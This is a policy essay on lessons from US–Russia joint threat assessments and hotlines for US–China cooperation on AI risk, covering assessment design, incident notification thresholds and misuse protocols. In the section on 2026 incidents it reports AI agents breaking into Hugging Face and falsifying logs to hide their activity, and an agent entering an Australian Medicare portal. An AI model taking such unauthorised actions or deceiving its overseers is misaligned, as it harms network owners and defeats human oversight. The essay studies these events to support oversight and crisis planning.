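The first joint expert paper came out of a dispute over missile defence. The Bush administration planned to put ten interceptor missiles in Poland and a radar in the Czech Republic, citing a future threat from Iran, but Russia suspected that the real targets were its own missiles. In 2007 the EastWest Institute, a think tank that brought rivals together for private talks, convened sixteen Americans and Russians in Moscow, including James Jones, a retired American general, and Anatoly Safonov, a representative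 of the Russian president. As the institute's *Iran's Nuclear and Missile Potential* recounts, they could not agree on what Iran intended. They decided to ask scientists what Iran could technically do and to leave motives and policy until later.

Six American and six Russian experts did the work. David Holloway, a historian at Stanford University, led the Americans, who included the physicists Richard Garwin and Theodore Postol. Leonid Ryabikhin led the Russians. According to the EastWest Institute's preface, *EWI's 2009 U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment on Iran* (2009), the teams worked separately and held joint meetings that often lasted well into the night. Neither government had to hand over secrets. Holloway told the Stanford News Service (*Stanford's David Holloway on Obama's missile defense plan*, 2009) that the teams had relied on videos of Iranian missile tests and on reports by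 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitored Iran's nuclear sites.

Holloway expected the writing to take three weeks, but it took five months because both sides had to accept every word. He told the EastWest Institute that the Russians were reluctant to mention a transfer of technology between Russia and Iran. The Americans tended to think Iran was closer to a nuclear device than the Russians did.

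The group briefed Jones, by then Obama's national security adviser, and senior Russian officials in February 2009, and published its paper on 19 May. It concluded that Iran posed no current threat with intermediate-range or intercontinental missiles, and that the planned defences would not be dependable if one emerged. It recommended that the United States suspend the deployment.

The paper contained no formal dissent, so the disagreements appeared elsewhere. Defense Daily's *New Report By Russian And U.S. Analysts Sees No Iranian Nuke-Tipped ICBM* reported that Lieutenant General Patrick O'Reilly, who ran the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency, called the paper "not accurate". It also noted that the American experts included known critics of missile defence. Three outside specialists, David Montague, Uzi Rubin and Dean Wilkening, disputed the technical analysis. Geoffrey Forden, a missile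 analyst who had commented on an early draft, wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *More Debate Re* (2009) that the main dispute was over how much foreign help Iran had received and how much more it would need. The institute published the critics' papers on its website with a reply from Holloway and Postol.

### How the forecasts held up

Fox News reported the group's estimates when the paper came out. They compare with later events as follows:

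| Forecast of May 2009 | Later events |
|---|---|
| A simple nuclear device one to three years after Iran removes the inspectors | Not tested: Iran was still a "threshold" state in 2025, without a known weapon |
| A warhead that fits on a missile about five years after that | Not tested, for the same reason |
| A missile able to carry a one-tonne nuclear warhead about 2,000 km in perhaps six to eight years | Iran tested a missile with roughly this range and payload the next day, but has no known warhead |
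| An intercontinental missile in at least 10 to 15 years without substantial outside technology | Correct so far: there was still none nearly 17 years later |

The last forecast has the best record. According to Landay, Pamuk and Slattery (2026), the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged in 2025 that Iran could take until 2035 to develop a militarily viable intercontinental missile, and that was still its judgement in February 2026. An American air force intelligence centre had said in 2009 that Iran could have one by 2015. The joint group did better than this centre but no better than the American intelligence agencies as a whole, whose May 2009 estimate reportedly put the missile no earlier than 2020. The group's forecast of "at least 10 to 15 years" was also cautious, since only an unusually early missile could have proved it wrong.

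The forecast for the shorter-range missile gave a single date for two technologies, the missile and a nuclear warhead small enough for it to carry. On 20 May 2009, the day after publication, Iran successfully tested the Sejjil, a solid-fuel missile that the group had lacked the data to analyse. In *A Technical Analysis of the Sejjil Ballistic Missile*, Postol (2009) calculated that it could carry a one-tonne warhead about 2,200 km. He thought this left the timetable unchanged, because Iran would still need about six years to make a small enough nuclear warhead. He also estimated that a version able to reach northern Europe would weigh at least 65 tonnes and could hardly move by road. Postol wrote this addendum in his own name, so the group did not have to negotiate every word again.

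The nuclear forecasts are hard to score because they depended on conditions that Iran did not meet. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) describes Iran during the conflict of 2023–25 as a state that could have built a weapon quickly but had not done so. The estimates also assumed that Iran had no secret enrichment plants, as the experts explained when they briefed members of the UN Security Council on 4 June 2009 (summarised in EastWest Institute, 2009). That September, the American, British and French leaders revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant near Qom. The plant was not yet working, but the announcement cast doubt on the experts' assumption within four months of the briefing.

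The group had also expected that Iran would have to remove the inspectors before making a bomb, and that this would warn the world. JINSA (2026), an American think tank that advocates close military ties with Israel, reports that Iran has shut inspectors out of all but its safeguarded power and research reactors. But American and Israeli forces attacked Iranian nuclear sites in the same period, so shutting out inspectors no longer clearly shows that Iran has decided to build a weapon.

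### Whether the 2009 assessment changed policy

On 17 September 2009 Obama cancelled the sites in Poland and the Czech Republic and replaced them with defences against shorter-range missiles. The EastWest Institute cites The Wall Street Journal's view that the institute's paper played a role, and Holloway found the decision very close to the group's conclusion. The paper certainly reached someone who could act on it, since Jones had attended the first meeting in Moscow and received the briefing in February.

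Jones gave a different explanation. He told The Washington Times (2009) that American intelligence on Iran's missile tests drove the decision, after about 50 meetings of senior officials since March, and that better relations with Russia were "an ancillary benefit". The intelligence matched the joint paper in indicating that an intercontinental missile was further off, but differed from it in indicating that missiles able to reach parts of Europe were closer than officials had thought. Stanford's news service also credited some influence to a separate study based on the work of Wilkening, one of the joint paper's critics.

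The paper may have made the decision easier to defend, but there is no good evidence that Obama would have decided otherwise without it. It may have had more effect on diplomacy. Two months after it was published, the two presidents ordered their officials to analyse missile threats together. The institute had already reported that both countries' foreign ministers saw value in joint assessments.

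In those official talks, the two governments learned where their estimates differed and why, but they did not settle the argument over missile defence. In December the Russians still maintained that Iran and North Korea posed no threat that required it.

### Nuclear terrorism, 2011

The second assessment was about whether terrorists could build and use a nuclear bomb. Harvard's Belfer Center and the Institute for U.S. and Canadian Studies in Moscow worked on it for nearly a year and released it in both countries on 6 June 2011. Matthew Bunn, Yuri Morozov, Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, Simon Saradzhyan, William Tobey, Viktor Yesin and Pavel Zolotarev wrote it. According to the Belfer Center, the Elbe Group, whose members had served in the American and Russian armed forces and intelligence services, also took part. They knew how their governments thought about secret threats but no longer had to defend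 an official position.

In *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn, Mowatt-Larssen and colleagues (2011) called the threat urgent and real. They judged it plausible that a technically sophisticated group could make and detonate a crude bomb if it obtained enough fissile material (uranium or plutonium). They did not claim that this was likely, but argued that the damage would be so great that even a small probability justified urgent action. This meant the two sides did not have to agree on how likely an attack was.

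The choice of evidence probably helped as well. The paper presented al-Qaeda and terrorist groups from the North Caucasus together as one case study, since both had said they sought nuclear weapons and had tried to get them. The United States was more worried about al-Qaeda and Russia about the Caucasus groups, so the paper covered the threat that worried each government more. An American–Chinese paper on AI misuse could likewise include the case that matters most to each country.

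The paper recommended closer police and intelligence cooperation against nuclear smuggling and better protection of nuclear plants and radioactive materials. Robert Gard, a retired American general, pointed out that the United States and Russia held about 90% of the world's nuclear weapons and weapons-grade material, so they could do much of this themselves.

The published summaries record no dissent, but the two sides still differed on how to respond to the threat. Defense One's *New Report Says Russia, U.S. Must Do More to Prevent Nuclear Terrorism* (2013) describes a 2011 exercise in Moscow in which former military, police and diplomatic officials from both countries responded to an imagined nuclear terrorism crisis. The exercise was useful because it revealed significant differences between the two sides that a general statement about the threat could hide. The same institutions used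 the results in a second report in 2013, which called on both governments to do more. No government decision is known to have resulted from the 2011 paper, so the evidence that it changed policy is weaker than for the Iran paper.

### The International AI Safety Report

The nearest counterpart for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the first global summit on AI safety, held in Britain in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. More than 100 independent experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. They review existing research on general-purpose AI and do not recommend policies.

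For the international report, governments and international bodies nominate members of an advisory panel, which comments on drafts, but the writers have the final say over the text. The 2009 group instead gave each national team a veto over every word, which could lead to deadlock. The international report avoids that risk, but a government can more easily say that it never agreed to the result.

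The International AI Safety Report describes competing views where experts disagree. Its first full edition, published in January 2025, said that some experts found loss of control implausible, others thought it likely, and a third group considered it only modestly likely but severe enough to deserve attention. The report did not divide these views by country. That suits a scientific review, but a Chinese official could not learn from it how far American government experts share a given worry.

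About 30 countries and international organisations backed the 2026 edition, including China, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The United States supported the first edition but declined to back the second, as Bengio confirmed, so the report is not a position that Washington and Beijing already share. Their experts could still use it as a common collection of evidence and note where either team disagrees with it, which would save them from reviewing the same research again.

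### Defining a "genuine security threat"

An assessment does not oblige governments to act. Before the September talks, Adam Conner, Damian Murphy and Jonathan Fritz proposed in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that the two governments go further and define a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would require them to slow its development. They also proposed an emergency line, a working group, open publication of research on controlling AI and a statement by the two presidents.

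The phrase came from a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, which many observers read as a list of China's conditions for the talks. In it, CCTV called for distinguishing genuine security threats from "merely technological competition". The think tank treated this as an opening and advised starting with a narrow definition that the governments could widen later. It also suggested that American officials begin with a technical briefing on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and take questions from the Chinese officials.

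If experts agree that an AI system could copy itself to outside computers and resist removal, each government can accept this and still carry on as before. With a definition tied to action, the governments might agree that if a developer in either country confirms such a case, both will halt training of similar models until they understand the cause. Agreeing in advance on what counts as an emergency would keep them from having to argue about it during one.

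This is much harder to write because each side will consider the consequences of the wording before accepting it. For example, the Russians had defined a threat as something that would require missile defences, so admitting in December 2009 that Iran posed one would have weakened their case against the American sites. Similarly, an American official may resist a definition that an American model is likely to meet first, and a Chinese official may be suspicious of one that would keep China behind.

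One practical difficulty is that the company that has to report the danger would also bear the cost of the pause. China would want proof that the rules bound American companies, since CCTV's second condition was that rules must be "equally effective" against them. A pause would also need verification, as red lines do. According to the think tank, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab has noted that Chinese writers define "loss of control" in many different ways. A negotiator who wanted to avoid a commitment could use any of these definitions to do so.

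Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September, saying that China would not join one. The think tank hoped that Chinese cooperation might change his mind, but conceded that it might not. The texts that the two governments published later that month contain no such definition. The governments would find it easier to agree on a definition that obliged them only to consult within a day or two, and it would still commit them to some action.

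### An example: AI agents in foreign networks

The following one-page assessment is invented, including both estimates. It only illustrates the form.

| Item | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | How likely is it that during 2027 at least one AI agent operated from one country will enter a network in the other without permission and interrupt an essential service for an hour or more? |
| Terms | "Without permission" means that the network's owner did not allow the entry and no person ordered it. "Essential service" means power, water, hospitals, banking or emergency calls. |
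| Agreed facts | In 2026 American developers disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. |
| American estimate (invented) | 18% |
| Chinese estimate (invented) | 64% |
| Difference of fact | The American team expects 10 intrusions in the year. The Chinese team expects 20, because it believes that companies fail to notice or report many of them. |
| Difference of inference | The American team gives each intrusion a 2% chance of interrupting a service, because it expects developers' new safeguards to stop most agents early. The Chinese team gives it 5%. |
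| Difference of value | The Chinese team would treat any entry into a government network as serious, even without an interruption. |
| Evidence that would help | Counts of intrusions from both countries' network operators, and the time developers took to stop each agent. |

If the intrusions are independent of each other, the chance of at least one interruption is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where n is the number of intrusions and p is the chance that any one of them interrupts a service. The American figures give 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and the Chinese figures give 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

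The disagreement about how well the safeguards work affects the estimate slightly more than the disagreement about the number of unreported intrusions. If the American team accepted the Chinese count of 20 intrusions but kept its own 2%, its estimate would rise to 33%. If it kept its count of 10 but accepted the Chinese 5%, the estimate would rise to 40%. The teams should therefore look at the safeguards first. The difference of value doesn't affect either percentage, but the governments would have to deal with it before deciding which intrusions to report to each other.

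### Vague wording and selective disclosure

Two teams under pressure to agree can settle on a sentence vague enough for both to sign, such as "AI agents could probably pose serious cross-border risks in the coming years." The Arms Control Association's *Evaluating the Latest Iranian ICBM Threat Assessment* criticised this kind of language in an American report on whether Iran could test an intercontinental missile by 2015, noting that "could probably" might mean a 10% or a 60% chance. The American report also didn't define "develop and test", so a missile that exploded on the launch pad might have counted as a success.

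To avoid vague forecasts, the teams should describe each event, set a date and give the probability as a number or a range. If they cannot agree on a number, they should print both. An official who reads "18% and 64%" can see that the teams disagree and ask about it, but "could probably" would hide the disagreement.

Selective disclosure is harder to detect because every sentence in the joint paper can still be true. In 2009, the Russian experts were reluctant to mention technology transfers. These were one of the largest uncertainties in the assessment, since the forecast for an intercontinental missile held only if Iran received no substantial outside help. In an AI assessment, if an American team left out what an unreleased model did in testing and a Chinese team reported only incidents that had already reached the press, their joint estimates of the risk would be too low.

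Each team can reduce the danger by listing the kinds of evidence it used and the kinds it had to leave out, without revealing their contents. If one team says it did not include tests of unreleased models, the other knows to treat a low estimate with caution. The teams can also invite critics to respond in public, as the EastWest Institute did. If an incident later comes to light that one team must have known about but did not disclose, the other will have reason to trust its next paper less.

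## Warning each other about AI incidents

A joint assessment estimates how likely an event is, but once a serious one has happened, the two governments need a quick way to tell each other. Trump and Xi agreed in September on a channel for this, but the September texts do not specify which incidents it would cover. In November, Bessent did not explain how officials would handle alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

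### From detection to reply

Suppose an AI agent run by an American company gets into the computers of a Chinese port and deletes part of the shipping schedule. A notification would take five steps:

1. The company notices what its agent has done, stops it and tells the American government.
2. American officials check the report against a threshold that both governments agreed on beforehand.
3. If the incident is serious enough, a duty officer sends Beijing a short notice on a standard form.
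4. A Chinese duty officer confirms receipt within a fixed time, perhaps an hour. The officer does not have to comment on the contents, and so does not need a minister's permission to reply.
5. The Americans send corrections and new findings, and the Chinese send questions. Technicians on both sides check whether the agent left anything behind.

The first notice can be brief. In a hypothetical case, the US government might write to the Chinese government, "An AI agent operated by a US company entered a port network in your country at about 02:00 today. No person ordered this. The company has stopped the agent. We do not yet know what it changed. We will send an update in six hours." The Chinese government might not believe all of this, but it would know whom to ask and when to expect more.

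The port might notice the intrusion before the company does, so the channel should also carry questions. Chinese officials could then ask whether an American system is involved before they decide what to do.

### The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy proposal

After the Beijing summit in May, Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, worked out a design for such a channel. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* defines an incident as a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions, is compromised or misused, or behaves unexpectedly, and so endangers life or property. The event must also require an urgent, large-scale response. The definition excludes slow problems, such as a model whose performance gradually gets worse.

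They set out seven principles. The channel should be:

- bilateral, because the two countries lead in AI and a small number of parties is easier to coordinate
- narrow in scope, with regular exchanges between emergencies to keep it working
- voluntary and for communication only
- limited to shared risks, such as misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders
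- formally recognised by both governments, with provisions for renewal
- run by civilian agencies
- open to later changes in scope or membership.

The State Department could lead on the American side, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests advanced models with their developers. The State Department already runs the American end of a similar link with Russia, and CAISI knows the developers. China's foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates AI and oversees security assessments of models before release. Elmgren and Koh also consider putting the Cyberspace Administration in charge, since the foreign ministry lacks technical expertise.

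The proposal includes three tiers that determine when and how the governments use the channel. The post previews a longer report and does not list the tiers, but it draws on an industry body's distinction, made by the Frontier Model Forum, between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. Tiers along these lines might be a monthly exchange about minor faults, a same-day notice of a serious incident, and an immediate call between senior officials if harm is spreading.

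In her September article, Xiao suggested a smaller first step, in which the relevant agencies would name emergency contact points that could develop into a fuller crisis mechanism. She also pointed to a gap in both countries between the companies and universities that understand the most advanced systems and the officials who have authority in a crisis. The contact points would be of limited use if they could not reach a company's engineers at night.

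### Three choices about the channel's design

The two governments would first have to decide whether notification should be voluntary. They can set up a voluntary channel quickly because neither gives anything up. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels for this reason, but warns American officials not to let the talks drift towards enforceable limits on AI. With a voluntary channel, however, a government has the most reason to stay silent about its most embarrassing incidents. A binding duty could not force it to report them either, but it would let officials send a notice without first having to argue that doing so was in the national interest. The governments could combine the two approaches by promising to report a very short list of events and keeping other reports voluntary.

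Elmgren and Koh prefer civilian agencies because military contacts are especially likely to break down in a political dispute. However, officers in a military command might be the ones who misread an incident, so a civilian office would have to be able to reach them at once. The American end of the nuclear link with Russia deals with this by having a diplomat as director and a senior military officer as deputy. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a later proposal by Godek and Elmgren from the same institute, includes military as well as civilian subgroups and would adapt existing defence channels for incidents involving military AI in the physical world. It would also have the two sides jointly review each incident afterwards.

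The hardest choice is whether warnings should cover attacks that one government blames on the other. Elmgren and Koh would leave these to other channels. An office that receives accusations will soon be answering them with denials, which may make its staff less willing to pass on ordinary technical news. But at the start of an incident, nobody may know whether a government was behind it. If officials wait until they are sure an intrusion was accidental, their notice will come too late to prevent a mistake.

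The channel could instead accept any incident whose cause is unknown. If investigators later blame a government, diplomats can take up the accusation elsewhere while the technicians continue to exchange the information they need to stop the damage.

### A threshold borrowed from disease control

Governments have had a comparable problem with epidemics. They want early warning of dangerous outbreaks but cannot report every case of food poisoning. The International Health Regulations, which members of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised in 2005, contain a decision instrument for determining what to report. Countries must report even a single case of a few diseases, including smallpox, SARS and new types of human influenza. For other events, national officials answer four questions. If the answer to at least two is yes, they must notify the WHO within 24 hours of completing their assessment.

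The two governments could adapt the questions for AI as follows. The right-hand column is only an illustration.

| Question about a disease event | Possible question about an AI incident |
|---|---|
| Is the effect on public health serious? | Has the incident caused serious harm, or could it soon do so? |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Did the system do something that its developer did not expect or cannot explain? |
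| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | Has the incident reached the other country, or could it? |
| Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade? | Could the other government mistake it for a deliberate attack? |

The port intrusion would pass the test based on the last three questions, even if the deleted schedule caused no serious harm. A long failure of an American chatbot would not pass if engineers understood the cause and nobody in China was affected, even if many customers complained.

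The port intrusion might not count as an incident under Elmgren and Koh's definition, because it may not require a large-scale response. Their narrower definition would limit the number of messages, but it could exclude the events that a government is most likely to misread, since an intruder that has not yet done any damage looks much like a spy.

American analysts differ on which incidents would trigger a warning. Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that, before the September summit, American officials had proposed alerts for incidents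 that count as national security threats. Of these thresholds, only Triolo's would clearly cover an intrusion that did no damage.

A short list of AI events that always require notification would be useful when a developer can see the danger but not the harm. If thieves copy a model's weights, for example, the company may know within hours but never learn what the thieves did with them. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists three such events: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the loss of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over a system. It found that the European Union's AI Act and California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, mostly require harm to have occurred before a company has to report. Under the Californian law, a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or damage to property.

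Gomez and colleagues then applied their own eight criteria to ten incidents, asking at each stage what evidence was available and whether it would have led to international action. They would have escalated five incidents, issued a lower-level alert for two, and discarded three. One of the two lower-level alerts concerned an autonomous agent that had acted against its operators' aims, and one of the discarded cases was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The results show that criteria written to catch early warnings can still miss a worrying case, but they cannot show how often such a threshold would fail in practice, because the same team chose the cases and wrote the criteria.

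The test also supports counting related incidents together. European rules already require financial firms to group computer failures that share a cause. If the same version of a model breaks into ten small businesses in one week, each intrusion may be too minor to report, but together they suggest that the developer has lost control of something.

### How the WHO's speed rule has fared

The 24-hour limit starts only after national officials have assessed an event. In the West African Ebola epidemic, the first known patient fell ill in Guinea in December 2013, but the government did not notify the WHO until March 2014. For most of that time, doctors did not know that they were dealing with Ebola, so no rule about sending notices could have prevented that delay.

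The early weeks of COVID-19 exposed other weaknesses. On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China found a public statement about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health authority. The WHO asked for confirmation on 1 January, and Chinese officials provided information on 3 January, although the regulations call for a first reply within 24 hours. In 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the international response at the request of the WHO's members, concluded that the regulations did more to constrain rapid action than to help it.

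A government that reports an outbreak risks travel bans and lost trade, and the WHO cannot punish one that delays. Governments would face similar incentives with AI incidents. An American report about a dangerous model could give Chinese officials an argument for banning American software, and a Chinese report could lead to new export controls. The two governments could promise not to use a report as grounds for sanctions, but neither could be sure the other would keep its promise.

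The WHO, however, had a right to ask about the public statement, and it received an answer within two days. It would probably have waited longer if it could have acted only on formal notices. This is a good reason to let each side of an AI channel ask about press reports and unexplained activity on its own networks.

### The record of hotlines

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their first direct line after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when messages travelled slowly and the Soviet ambassador relied on a telegraph company's runner. *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024), a Lawfare article, describes how leaders later used the line to try to calm crises, including the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. The line let them talk, but it came with no rules about which events they had to report.

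The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to warn each other about nuclear incidents in the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, signed in September 1971. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. They also had to do so if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or showed signs of interference. In other unexplained nuclear incidents, each side could inform the other or ask for information. An AI agreement could copy much of this, including the coverage of "unexplained" incidents, so that a government could send a warning before it had found the cause.

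In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in their capitals. The centres' staff mostly exchange routine messages, such as advance notice of missile launches and the data that arms control treaties require. They sent many thousands under the New START treaty alone before Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. Russia then stopped sending the notices that the treaty required but said it would keep announcing long-range missile launches under a 1988 agreement. The Pentagon said that Russia also used the risk reduction channel in November 2024, almost three years after launching its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, to warn the United States shortly before firing a new type of missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

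The United States and Russia extended this system to cyber incidents in June 2013. They agreed to exchange technical information between their emergency response teams, use the risk reduction centres for urgent questions about incidents, and set up a telephone line between senior security officials. In October 2016 the Obama administration used the link between the centres, which was meant to prevent misunderstandings, to accuse Moscow of interfering in the American presidential election and warn it against doing so. The link was useful because the message reached Moscow quickly, but it did not help the two governments agree on who was responsible.

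The American experience with China has been worse. According to Elmgren and Koh, Chinese officials did not answer hotline calls after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. They add that China left the separate defence line unused during House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023. The defence line would also be a poor choice for an AI emergency because officials must give 48 hours' notice of a call.

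Washington and Moscow had treaties that gave each of them a reason to read the other's messages every day. The United States and China have no comparable treaty on AI, so they would need other regular uses for a channel, such as tests of the line or notices about flaws in software that both countries use. Xiao includes notices of AI vulnerabilities among the subjects she would like the two governments to work on. Routine use would make an answer in a crisis more likely, but it would not guarantee one.

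### Two incidents in 2026 as tests of speed

The July attack on Hugging Face involved nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models, according to VOA, citing Reuters. They broke in during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the attack took place on 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, nine days after it began.

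Suppose the target had been a Chinese company. American officials could not have told Beijing before 20 July that an American developer's agents were responsible, because the developer did not know. The Chinese company would have discovered the attack first, and by 16 July its government could have asked Washington about it. American officials could then have asked their largest developers to check their systems. Asking through the channel might therefore have brought an answer sooner than requiring OpenAI to report.

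Help can also come from another country without a warning channel. Xiao writes that an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai ultimately helped contain the Hugging Face attack.

In the other case, the warning took much longer. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent reportedly gained access to an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government reportedly learned of this on 10 September, 84 days later. These dates do not show how much of the delay came before OpenAI noticed and how much came afterwards. This matters because better monitoring would help a company notice sooner, while a legal deadline would make it report sooner once it had noticed.

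A faster line between the governments would have made little difference in either case. If officials had needed 48 hours to arrange a call, as they do on the US–China defence line, the total delay would have been 11 days for Hugging Face and 86 days for Medicare. With a channel that took an hour, it would have been about 9 and 84 days. The governments can't warn each other about incidents they don't yet know about, so most of the improvement would have to come from companies detecting and reporting incidents sooner.

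### What companies have to tell their governments

Triolo likewise told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and could then agree on a threshold for telling each other about them.

American rules on reporting incidents are incomplete. California's law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report would go to the state first, and officials in Washington might still hear nothing for two weeks. Some companies have also made voluntary promises. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) records one by Anthropic to notify the federal government if a model needed more than a certain level of protection.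 Officials would then learn about the model's capabilities, but not necessarily about an incident.

The voluntary accord that AI companies signed with the White House may lead to more monitoring. On 3 December, officials met SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for carrying it out, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of 2026, the companies are to hire external auditors and announce controls to keep models from accessing outside systems in unexpected ways. Such controls could help a company notice an intrusion sooner. The milestones the White House announced did not include a deadline for reporting intrusions to the government.

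China has had legal duties for longer. According to the Future of Life Institute, rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to act "promptly" when they find illegal content or misuse, and to inform the authorities. These rules mainly cover what a model produces and how people use it, so they fit less well when an agent acts by itself in somebody else's network.

The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty companies and found that 60% of the American ones, but none of the Chinese ones, published detailed information about new risks involving their products. This does not show that Chinese officials know less, since a company could tell its regulator everything without publishing it. But American officials would have few public reports from Chinese companies to check a Chinese notice against.

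The two countries may also rank incidents differently. *AI Safety in China #23* describes a Chinese standard with four levels of severity, based on the importance of the affected services or data, business losses and harm to society. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security is an example of the highest level. A Chinese official might consider a notice about such misinformation the most urgent kind, while an American official might see it as a request to help suppress political speech. The governments would need to agree before a crisis on which incidents require a notice, perhaps by testing their threshold on past incidents.

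Elmgren and Koh agree that domestic reporting is underdeveloped in both countries, but advise the governments to start setting up the channel anyway because that will take time. This seems sensible as long as neither side treats a lack of notices as proof that there have been no incidents. In the first years, many notices would probably arrive late because the sending government had only just learned of the incident itself.

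### False alarms

If the threshold for warning the other country is low enough to include most serious incidents, it will also include many harmless ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers record 1,000 suspicious events in a year and 10 of them are serious incidents that affect the other country. If 90% of those 10 and 2% of the rest meet the threshold, officials will send 9 justified notices and about 20 false alarms, so fewer than a third of the notices will be about serious incidents.

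False alarms are tolerable if nobody has to take drastic action in response to a notice. The sender should say how confident it is and withdraw the notice if it proves wrong. Neither government should treat a withdrawn notice as an embarrassment or as evidence of a trick, or officials will start to wait for certainty before sending one. If false alarms begin to crowd out real warnings, the governments can raise the threshold at their next meeting or move minor events to the regular exchange.

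### Silence

The unanswered calls of 1999 and 2001 followed public confrontations, when even answering the phone can have political meaning. An automatic acknowledgement from a duty officer has less political meaning. The governments can agree in advance that it confirms only that the message has arrived, and does not mean that the recipient accepts the sender's account or promises restraint.

A notice may also go unanswered because the officer who receives it doesn't know which agency can deal with it, or whether anyone may discuss it with foreigners. Asia Society warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and authorise follow-up, the leaders' support will produce a channel but no working process behind it. Exercises would show both sides such gaps, for example if a test message sent at 3 a.m. on a holiday got no answer until noon.

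Political disputes are harder to plan for. Kimmel wrote in ChinaTalk that unrelated issues had derailed earlier talks between the two countries. The governments could promise to keep the line open during disputes about Taiwan or trade, but either could break that promise. Each should therefore have another way to deliver an urgent warning, such as through its embassy, and should not assume that an unanswered message is a sign of hostility.

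### Deliberate deception

A government could break into a foreign network on purpose and then blame a runaway AI agent, and the victim would have good reason to suspect this. One official involved in unofficial US–China talks on military AI told DefenseScoop (2024) that people would normally assume an incident was intentional. A military could not prove that it had destroyed something by accident unless it had already done extensive work on safety standards and transparency.

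A notice should therefore include details that the victim can use without trusting the sender, such as when the agent entered, which accounts it used and how to block it. Details that let the port's engineers remove the intruder are useful even if the sender's explanation is false. They also discourage lying, because an intelligence service that passed off its own intrusion as an accident would lose its access to the network. A service that had already finished its work might accept that loss, so accurate technical details do not prove that the intrusion was an accident.

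A government that receives a warning can continue its own investigation and reserve the right to respond. A notification agreement need not excuse the sender from responsibility for the damage. If the sender repeatedly claimed to have damaged the same kind of military or government target by accident, its claims would become hard to believe, especially if it refused to take part in reviews afterwards.

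One side might also use a question to deceive, asking about an invented intrusion to find out how closely the other monitors its developers or which weaknesses it knows about. The officials who answer can say only whether they have found a connection and whether it has stopped, without explaining how they found it. Triolo expects the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information, and this applies as much to the answers as to the notices.

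## Acting together against malicious use of AI

The notices described above are mainly for AI systems that go wrong. To counter deliberate misuse, the two governments can also act before any harm occurs. They can tell each other what attempted misuse looks like, agree on minimum safeguards, protect models from theft and investigate suspects in both countries. In May 2026 the United States announced talks on keeping powerful models from dangerous users, but the talks have produced little so far.

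### The protocol that Bessent announced

After the Beijing summit, Bessent said the two countries would discuss a "protocol" to prevent powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, as Elmgren and Koh reported. "Non-state actors" literally includes universities and private companies, so officials would have to say which users they meant, presumably terrorists and criminals. They would also have to decide what to do about models that anyone can download.

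In September Kimmel still found few details of the planned talks. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed a different idea, a system of alerts about AI incidents. He kept chip export controls out of the proposal. The two presidents adopted the alert system within a week. The AI passages in their published lists of outcomes do not mention a protocol on non-state actors.

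In November Bessent planned to discuss "AI safety protocols", model testing and the emergency channel with He Lifeng in Shenzhen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026), which noted that the talks had produced few tangible results. It is unclear whether these protocols were the one Bessent had announced in May. After the summit, the result he stressed was the understanding on military AI. The protocol appears to have become part of the wider dialogue, and its contents are still undecided.

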